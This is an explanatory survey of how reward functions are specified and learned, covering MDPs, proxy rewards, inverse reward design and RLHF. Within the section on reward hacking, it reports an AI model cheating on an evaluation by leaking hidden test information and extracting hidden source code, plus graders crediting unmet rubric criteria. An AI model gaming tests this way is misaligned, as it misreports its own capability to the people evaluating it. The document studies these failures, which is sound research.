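# Where learned reward functions come from, and when it is enough that they give the same optimal policy

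## What is a reward function, and what does it ask an agent to do?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Everything outside the agent is the environment. A reward function is the rule that produces the rewards. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time, so the reward function largely determines which behaviour training favours. A designer may write the rule by hand, a model may learn it from people's judgements, or an algorithm may infer it from people's behaviour. The mathematics below is the same in each case.

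All this assumes that we can express anything we mean by a goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Some researchers doubt that this always works. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse mentions alternatives such as rewards with several components and temporal logic formulas, though he regards reward functions as a reasonable default.

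### A courier robot with one decision

A courier robot stands at the entrance of a building with a parcel for an office one floor up. It makes one choice, and then the job is over. The ramp is slow and safe. The stairs are quicker, so a parcel that arrives that way is worth more, but the robot sometimes falls. It can also stay where it is. Call the following reward function R1:

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Reward under R1 |
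|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Parcel arrives | 1 | 5 |
| Stairs | Parcel arrives | 0.8 | 10 |
| Stairs | Robot falls | 0.2 | −10 |
| Wait | Nothing happens | 1 | 0 |

Under R1, the stairs are worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 on average and the ramp is worth 5, so the robot should take the stairs.

Problems like this are called Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP has a set of states s (at the entrance, delivered, fallen) and a set of actions a (ramp, stairs, wait). A transition function τ gives the probability τ(s' | s, a) that action a in state s leads to next state s'; for the stairs, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The MDP also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

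"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a robot that has already fallen twice today is more likely to fall again, the number of falls belongs in the state.

The reward R(s, a, s') depends on the next state s' because the same action can turn out well or badly. One could instead average over the next states and assign 6 to "stairs at the entrance". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this changes none of the quantities defined below, but only for one particular transition function. The 6 is an average computed with that function's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

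### From single rewards to whole policies

Most problems go on for longer than one step, and then the agent has to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. The return of a trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) is its total discounted reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps late counts for 7.29, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The courier robot gets its only reward immediately after its choice and then is in a terminal state, where every further reward is zero, so γ makes no difference.

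A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. Chance enters through the policy and through the environment, so the natural score for a policy is its expected return:

J(π) = E[G], the average being over the trajectories that π produces.

For the courier, J(π) = 5 × π(ramp) + 6 × π(stairs), since waiting adds nothing. A robot that picks the ramp or the stairs with equal probability scores 5.5.

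We can also compute J from the policy's occupancy measure, which lists, for each transition (s, a, s'), the discounted probability that the policy passes through it, summed over all time steps. J is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. A robot that always takes the stairs has an entry of 0.8 for arriving and 0.2 for falling, which gives 6 again. The occupancy measure doesn't depend on the reward function, so J is linear in the rewards.

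J scores a policy as a whole. The value function scores a state:

V^π(s) = the expected return from state s onwards, if the agent follows π.

The Q-function scores an action in a state:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s')], the average being over next states s'.

The equation describes taking action a now, collecting the reward, and then following π from the resulting state. Equations like this one, which relate the value of one state to the values of the states after it, are called Bellman equations.

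A square's value can differ from the reward for leaving it. Sutton and Barto give an example of a five-by-five grid where an agent moves at random, with γ = 0.9, and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square earns a reward of 10 but sends the agent to the bottom edge, where it is more likely to lose points, so the square's value is only 8.8. Leaving another earns 5 and sends the agent to a square away from the edge, and its value is 5.3. An agent that considered only the next reward would overrate the first square and underrate the second.

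### Best policies, and all the others

Write V* and Q* for the values an agent gets by acting as well as possible from now on. They satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ V*(s')], with V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

At the entrance, under R1, Q* is 5 for the ramp, 6 for the stairs and 0 for waiting, so V* is 6. An action's optimal advantage is Q* − V*, which here is −1 for the ramp, 0 for the stairs and −6 for waiting. The optimal advantage is always zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

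An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return in a given environment. A finite MDP always has at least one and may have many. If the robot had arrived safely on only three climbs out of four, the stairs would have averaged 5, the same as the ramp, and any mix of the two would have been optimal.

The literature defines an optimal policy in two slightly different ways. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) counts any policy that maximises J as optimal. Skalse and Abate also require the policy to take only optimal actions in every state, including states it never visits. Suppose the ramp led past a storeroom. A policy that always takes the stairs could include the instruction "if in the storeroom, drive in circles for ever" without lowering J, since the robot never gets there, but it wouldn't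 be optimal by the stricter definition. The two definitions agree when the only decision is the one at the entrance.

J ranks all policies, and this ranking is called the policy ordering. Under R1, "always stairs" (6) ranks above "always ramp" (5), which ranks above "always wait" (0). The ordering also includes mixtures, such as taking the stairs five times in six and otherwise waiting, which scores 5 and ties with "always ramp". Such ties depend on the relative sizes of the rewards, so the ordering carries much more information than the name of the best action.

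*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to care about how a reward function ranks suboptimal policies. Training searches through a sequence of candidate policies that tend to score better and better, but it may not reach an optimal one. If it doesn't, the agent's behaviour depends on how the reward function ranks the policies along the way.

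Regret measures the cost of falling short. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it as the shortfall in expected return against an optimal policy:

Regret(π) = max J − J(π), the maximum being over all policies.

Under R1, "always ramp" has a regret of 1, "always wait" a regret of 6, and the coin-tosser a regret of 0.5. One can also compare two policies when neither is optimal, which is one reason Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove their guarantees for all pairs of policies. "Regret" is also commonly used for the loss a learner accumulates through its early mistakes, and Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how theorists study its growth over time. For comparing reward functions, the relevant regret is that of a finished policy, measured with the reward function that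 people actually care about.

### Choosing well most of the time

Anyone who wants to learn a reward function from people's choices needs some assumption about how the choices relate to the reward. Perfect optimality is a poor one, since people make mistakes. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

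π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a')), the sum being over all actions a' available in s.

The number β, which many papers call the rationality parameter, controls how reliably a person picks the better option. If a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is R1 controls the courier, they pick each action a third of the time at β = 0. At β = 1 they choose the stairs about 73% of the time, the ramp 27% and waiting 0.2%, with an expected return of about 5.7. At β = 5 they choose the stairs over 99% of the time, and their choices approach optimal as β goes to infinity.

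Only differences in value affect these probabilities. Adding 100 to all three values changes nothing, which is why some papers write the formula with advantages in place of Q*. The odds of choosing the stairs over the ramp are exp(β × (6 − 5)) whatever other options are available, so removing the option of waiting doesn't change them. This property is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts it among the model's theoretical attractions, but still urges researchers to look for alternatives. In one existing alternative, the random-utility model, people maximise values that have random noise added to them.

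In the formula, Q* is the value of an action if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational agent can therefore make errors now but evaluates its actions as though it will make none later, which is an odd assumption when there is more than one decision to make. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses a version that also includes the noise in the planning, so the values account for later errors. The two versions agree for the courier's single decision.

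*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decision-making, and notes that researchers ordinarily hold β fixed across all of a person's judgements. Boltzmann rationality models only imperfect optimising and, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses, does not account for learning or exploration. For example, it does not capture someone trying the stairs to find out how slippery they are, unless we add a separate assumption about how that person's estimates improve.

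### Three things that people call the agent's reward

In ordinary talk "the agent's reward" can refer to any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The true reward is the reward function that exactly expresses what the people concerned want, and usually nobody can write it down. The proxy reward is what training optimises, which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes as a learned or hand-specified function that captures the true reward imperfectly. Suppose R1 is the true reward, and a designer uses a proxy that gives the robot 1 point for any delivery and 0 otherwise. Under this proxy, the ramp earns 1 and the stairs earn 0.8 on average. A perfectly trained robot therefore takes the ramp, and its regret under R1 is 1.

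The goal a trained system comes to pursue can differ from the reward function used to train it. Suppose the robot was trained on R1, without error, but every training building had its stairs on the left. "Take the stairs" and "go left" would have earned the same reward throughout training. In a building with the stairs on the right, the robot might drive competently to the left and miss them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) conclude more generally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that optimising a reward function in training doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. The acquired goal needn't exist as a formula anywhere inside the system. Langosco and colleagues infer it from behaviour, by asking whether treating the policy as optimising some reward function explains its trajectories better than treating it as a mechanism with no goal.

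The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective" and the acquired goal the "behavioral objective". Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "proxy goal" for a goal that the agent might acquire instead of the right one, whereas a proxy reward, as defined above, is what the designers train on. Skalse also treats the two steps as separate problems. His research agenda concerns the step from true reward to proxy reward, and he concedes that the step from proxy reward to acquired goal may prove harder.

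A proxy can differ from the true reward and still give the same optimal policy. Suppose the designer gives 1 for arriving by the stairs, 0.5 for arriving by the ramp, and 0 for falling or waiting. Almost every number differs from R1, and falling is no longer penalised. But the stairs average 0.8 and the ramp 0.5, so the optimal policy is the same as before. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues observe that this is enough for someone who wants a reward function only to compute an optimal policy.

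Agreement on the best policy may not be enough for someone whose training run stops early. The policy "stairs 70% of the time, otherwise wait" scores higher than "always ramp" under the designer's numbers (0.56 to 0.5) but lower under R1 (4.2 to 5). A search using the designer's numbers could therefore move from the ramp to the mixture, improve its score, and leave the people in the building worse off. The two reward functions also agree on the best policy when four in five climbs succeed, but they might not if the stairs were wet. If a proxy only has to lead to the same behaviour as the true reward, what must the two agree on (the best policy, the whole ordering, or something in between), and in which environments?

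## How do designers write reward functions, and what do they leave out?

Mathewson (2024) writes in *The Reward Problem* that the reward in reinforcement learning most often comes from a function that a person programs by hand. The simplest such function takes a minute to write and rewards only success, like the rule that gave the courier robot 1 point for any delivery. But an agent that never stumbles on a success gets no hint about what to try next, and the rule gives a slow delivery the same reward as a quick one, even though the quick one is worth more.

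Designers who want more detail often list features of the agent's behaviour and give each one a weight. For the courier, the features might be parcels delivered, minutes taken and walls scuffed. The reward for a trajectory ξ is then

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains and w lists the weights. Choosing the weights is hard, since few people know how many minutes a scuffed wall is worth. A feature that the designer forgets has, in effect, a weight of zero.

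### Checkers, rubrics and generated code

Developers of language models train on success signals wherever a program can check the answer, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against unit tests, which check that the code gives the expected outputs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way, and gives the point values from a reproduction of that work. In the reproduction, a response earns 1 point for the right format and loses 1 for the wrong format. It earns 2 more for a correct answer, loses 1.5 for a wrong one, and loses 2 if it contains no answer that the program can read.

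These rules don't check whether the reasoning is sound or the prose is readable. DeepSeek followed the rule-based stage with other kinds of training, partly to improve the model's language. Still, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible, because a program is inexpensive to run, gives the same score every time and doesn't reward flattery. The guide adds that checkers are hard to game only "when the proxy equals the goal".

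Many tasks have no answer to match. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether a response meets each criterion. In the version that *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) sets out, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise.

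If a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for warning about a drug interaction and 2 for suggesting a follow-up, an answer that lacks only the warning scores 0.7. Partial credit matters when few answers meet every criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which uses rubrics written by experts, reports that the best model it tested met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks, so a pass-or-fail reward would have been zero on most of them. Experts are expensive, and in *MatrixReward* (2026) a language model instead writes three to five criteria for each of 2,560 prompts. Some rubrics also use programs for part of the grading. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grading model extracts an answer from the response, and a fixed program compares it with a target that the grading model is not given.

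Language models also write reward functions as code, mostly for robots. The best-known system, Eureka, gives a model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and the model proposes several reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each, then gives the model a summary of the results to help it write better ones. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The method is still in use. As a baseline, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a small version of it with GPT-6 Astra.

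That 83% needs a caveat because Eureka automates only the search for a reward that trains well. As *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out, the search relies on a fitness function, a measure of success that somebody has to supply beforehand.

### High scores for the wrong thing

The standard example of a reward that failed to serve its purpose comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was supposed to learn to race but was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. In the Manhattan Institute's account, it found a lagoon with three targets and circled there endlessly, hitting them repeatedly and never heading for the finish line. The designers had presumably meant the points to guide the agent toward winning. DeepMind (2020) notes that the points changed the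 optimal policy, which extra rewards can do unless they have a special form called potential shaping.

Ten years later the agents are far more capable, and checkers still reward things their designers didn't intend. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on what one does with such runs:

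| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The table also doesn't show which rewards OpenAI used, because METR was measuring the model, not training it. But the hidden tests in such an evaluation are the same kind of program that supplies verifiable rewards. A developer who used them for training without METR's extra scrutiny would have rewarded the exploits as successes.

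Rubrics can fail in two ways, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the grader had newly credited against the responses. On medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A typical error was to credit a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one.

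A better grader helped much less with the second kind of failure, in which the rubric omits something. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. But it checks its grader against a better one that uses the same criteria, so the comparison can't detect anything the criteria leave out. The two results may therefore be compatible, since training may tolerate a fair amount of noise in the grading and still go wrong because of a gap in the criteria.

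### When the designer's own objective is the wrong reward

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) questions whether the ideal reward function is identical to what the designer wants. The paper distinguishes a fitness function, which scores how well the agent's whole life went, from a reward function, which the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the candidate that leads a particular agent, with its particular learning algorithm, to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Finding it is called the optimal reward problem, and the answer need not be the fitness function itself.

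*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm is always at the end of one of the corridors, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of a different one. The bird can plan well, but it sees a worm only when standing on it and cannot remember which corridors it has searched. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward is 1 per worm.

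With that reward, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, whereas moving at random would have given it one every 167. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better reward and found one that put a small weight (0.147) on eating and a large one (0.989) on doing things the bird hadn't done recently in its current location. With this reward it ate a worm about every 13 steps, because the novelty bonus made up for the bird's lack of memory. An agent that could keep track of the worm's possible locations ate one every 9 steps.

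In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The special reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to find any worm, no reward beat the designer's objective. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward.

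This complicates the idea that a good proxy is one with the same optimal policy as the true reward. A limited agent may never find that policy. Its designer cares about the policy it does find, and a reward with a different optimum may lead the agent to a better one. Eureka's search has the same structure, using a fitness function to judge results and a separate reward function for training.

### Tasks that no reward function expresses

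Even if the agent has no limits and the designer knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable, there may be no reward function that expresses that behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if every policy in the set is optimal and no other deterministic policy is.

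Here is their example adapted to the courier robot. Each day the robot visits two buildings, one after the other, and takes either the ramp or the stairs in each. Its choice in the first building doesn't affect what happens in the second. Its owner wants it to take the ramp in one building and the stairs in the other, in either order, to spread the wear on its motors. The state includes only which building the robot is in.

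Write J(ramp, stairs) for the return of taking the ramp in the first building and the stairs in the second. Since the total is just the reward from one building plus the discounted reward from the other,

J(ramp, stairs) + J(stairs, ramp) = J(ramp, ramp) + J(stairs, stairs).

Each side contains the same four rewards. If both policies on the left are optimal, each reaches the maximum, so the two on the right must average the maximum too. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both reach it. Any reward function that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes "always ramp" and "always stairs" optimal.

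The designer can easily solve this case by having the state record how the robot entered the first building, then rewarding a different choice in the second. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from them becomes impractical. The designer can also replace the single-number reward with one that has several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such rewards can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies.

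Some of the impossibilities in the paper are more worrying than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which the designer wants to separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them if the score is the return from the starting state, but few designers would care. The two-building case is more serious because the unwanted policies behave differently. Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments and found that in nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible.

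For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues give designers an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. The algorithm requires a description of the environment, however. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even if no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment a robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward function.

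### Treating the written reward as evidence

In practice, designers write a reward for the environments they have in mind and then use it in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

Let v be the weights that the designer wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and M the training environment. Let φ(v) be the average features that the robot collects in M when it optimises v. Then w · φ(v) is how good the resulting behaviour is according to w. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M, though they make mistakes:

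P(v | w, M) = exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · φ(v')) and the sum is over every reward v' the designer could have written.

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the designer choosing between reward functions instead of actions. The number β now measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w).

Suppose the courier's designer could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot up the ramp and one that sends it up the stairs, and wrote the second. Take β = 1 and three equally likely candidates for the true reward:

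| Candidate true reward | Ramp | Stairs | Chance of writing the "stairs" reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5 | 6 | 73% | 49.97% |
| R1, minus 1.5 for crossing a wet floor | 5 | 6 | 73% | 49.97% |
| R1, but a fall costs 50 | 5 | −2 | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The designer's choice almost rules out the third candidate. It doesn't help the robot distinguish between the first two, because the training building had no wet floors and both candidates recommend the same behaviour there. So the robot shouldn't conclude that wet floors are harmless just because the designer didn't mention them.

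The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. In a new building, a shortcut to the stairs saves time worth 1 point but crosses a wet floor. The shortcut scores 7 under the first candidate and 5.5 under the second, while the dry route scores 6 under both. The shortcut has the higher average, about 6.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average is the same as planning with a single average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead draws samples from the posterior and picks the route whose worst score among the samples is highest. A few samples will almost certainly include the first two candidates and miss the third, so the robot takes the dry route.

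A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point against which to compare each route, because adding the same features to every route can change which one has the best worst case. The same addition makes no difference to a robot that maximises an average. In the preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in the training environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and a target. The true objective was to reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps had 5%. In the easier experiments, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. A robot that literally followed the written reward often drove through lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In a variation, two sensors gave matching readings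 throughout training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot that used inverse reward design went to the real target, which registered as such on both.

In the harder experiments the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. Inverse reward design still worked when the designer's reward was a direct function of those measurements. Both the literal robot and the cautious one did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and based the reward on the labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as target. Inverse reward design was harder to apply because the labels aren't a weighted sum of the measurements, so the method had to find a weighted sum that matched the robot's behaviour and also estimate the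 uncertainty in that sum.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy problem and leave large gaps. The researchers chose the written rewards themselves rather than testing human designers. They also assumed that mistakes are independent, whereas real designers may share blind spots. The robot can recover the true reward only if its list of candidates contains something close to it, and the experiments used only weighted sums. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), works with any set of candidates over which Bayesian inference is feasible. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar good things along with the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that robots will eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

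### One reward function for each environment

If a written reward is evidence, several of them are more evidence. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, start from a common frustration: a designer adjusts the weights to fix the robot's behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. They let the designer write a separate reward vᵢ for each environment Mᵢ, without worrying about whether the rewards agree. The robot then combines them:

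P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N).

Multiplying the terms assumes that the designer writes each reward independently. A candidate reward function remains plausible only if it explains why every written reward worked where it did.

Ratner and colleagues compared designing a single reward for all environments with designing a separate one for each. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot in five grid worlds. In another, 60 participants did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Every participant used both methods. Across the two studies, separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found the separate method much easier. Because part of the gain could have come from the Bayesian inference used with the separate rewards, the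 researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards, and separate rewards still did better.

The advantage depends on how the problem divides, and was clearest when each grid world contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. Each separate problem was as hard as the joint one when every world contained all five, and both methods were easy when each world contained only two.

The researchers also counted how many reward functions would produce the desired route in each environment. When there were many, participants found one quickly, but it led to more regret in new environments. When there were few, participants took longer but were more likely to find one close to the true reward function.

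The study's design makes both methods look better than they are, because participants could see the route the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that reproduced it. Outside the laboratory, designers have to work out the right behaviour for themselves, and they may not recognise a bad route until a robot has taken it.

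## How is a reward function learned from human feedback?

People who can't write a good reward function may still recognise good behaviour when they see it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. People compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which examples they prefer. The agent then trains with the reward model's output as its reward.

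Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Earlier researchers had also used comparisons, but mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features.

### From comparisons to a reward

The procedure is a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the system cuts its behaviour into clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds.
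2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its weights to predict all the answers collected so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward. The improved policy produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

The third step needs a formula that connects rewards to answers. Write r̂(σ) for the total reward that the model currently assigns to clip σ. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons, gives

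P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp(r̂(σ₁)) / [exp(r̂(σ₁)) + exp(r̂(σ₂))].

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Suppose the reward model assigns a reward of 2 to a clip of the courier robot delivering by the stairs and 1 to a clip of it delivering by the ramp. The predicted chance that a person prefers the stairs clip is then e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%.

Training minimises the loss

loss = −Σ log P(the clip that the person preferred),

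where the sum runs over all comparisons and a tie counts half in each direction. If the person picks the stairs, this comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If they pick the ramp, it adds 1.31, and training shifts the two rewards towards the ramp.

Only differences in reward matter, as in the Boltzmann formula, so even unlimited comparisons can't fully determine the reward. Christiano and colleagues shift the reward model's outputs to average zero before training the policy.

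*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also allows for mistaken answers. Under the plain formula, if someone accidentally chooses a fall worth −10 over a delivery worth 10, that answer adds 20 to the loss and can outweigh dozens of sensible ones. The paper therefore assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Every answer then has a predicted probability of at least 5%, so the misclick adds only about 3.

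Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. As with the simulated bird, a limited agent learned better from a reward that differed from the true one.

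The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions and took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per experiment. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

Repeating the loop mattered because, when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, an agent trained on such a model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

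### Language models, and judges that aren't people

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. The reward model is usually another language model with a final layer that outputs one number. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) lists ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 among the systems fine-tuned this way.

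The policy doesn't simply maximise the reward model's score. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give the usual objective as

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from the old ones. Here β is the price of moving, and has nothing to do with how rational anyone is. The penalty guards against overoptimisation, in which a policy finds responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

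By 2026, a language model often compares the responses instead of a person, usually following written instructions about what to prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic popularised a version called constitutional AI in 2022, in which the instructions are a list of principles. Using a model makes comparisons cheap, but the principles don't settle every case. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human annotators had a lot of discretion in applying such principles and often reached different judgements. Replacing the annotators with one AI judge gives a single interpretation of the principles, which may not be the right one.

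Developers have also started to use ratings alongside comparisons. Viano and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a comparison whether both responses were good, both were poor, or one was much better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is 5 points better loses about one comparison in 150, and one that is 10 points better loses about one in 22,000. Telling large gaps apart therefore takes very many comparisons, and the known guarantees for comparison-only methods weaken exponentially as the range of rewards grows.

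One of their methods adds a second term to the loss for each pair:

−log P(preferred response) + (rated gap − predicted gap)² / 2V.

V is the assumed variance of the ratings, so noisier ratings get less weight. With accurate ratings, the exponential term disappears from the guarantee, and some inaccuracy is tolerable. In tests on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method and a related one had the highest average win rates of the methods compared.

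Using ratings partly reverses a choice from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. In a dataset that Viano and colleagues discuss, the ratings come from GPT-4. They help to the extent that the gaps between GPT-4's ratings match those of the people whose preferences matter.

### Reading other behaviour as a choice

Suppose the courier robot is about to climb the stairs and somebody hits the off switch. That also says something about the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many such signals with one formula. They treat each as a choice from a set of options C, and use a "grounding" ψ to translate each option into robot behaviour:

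P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c'))), the sum being over all options c' in C.

If the behaviour has uncertain results, r is its expected reward. The kinds of feedback differ in their options and groundings:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
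| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |

Inverse reward design fits the same pattern, with the rewards that a designer could have written as the options.

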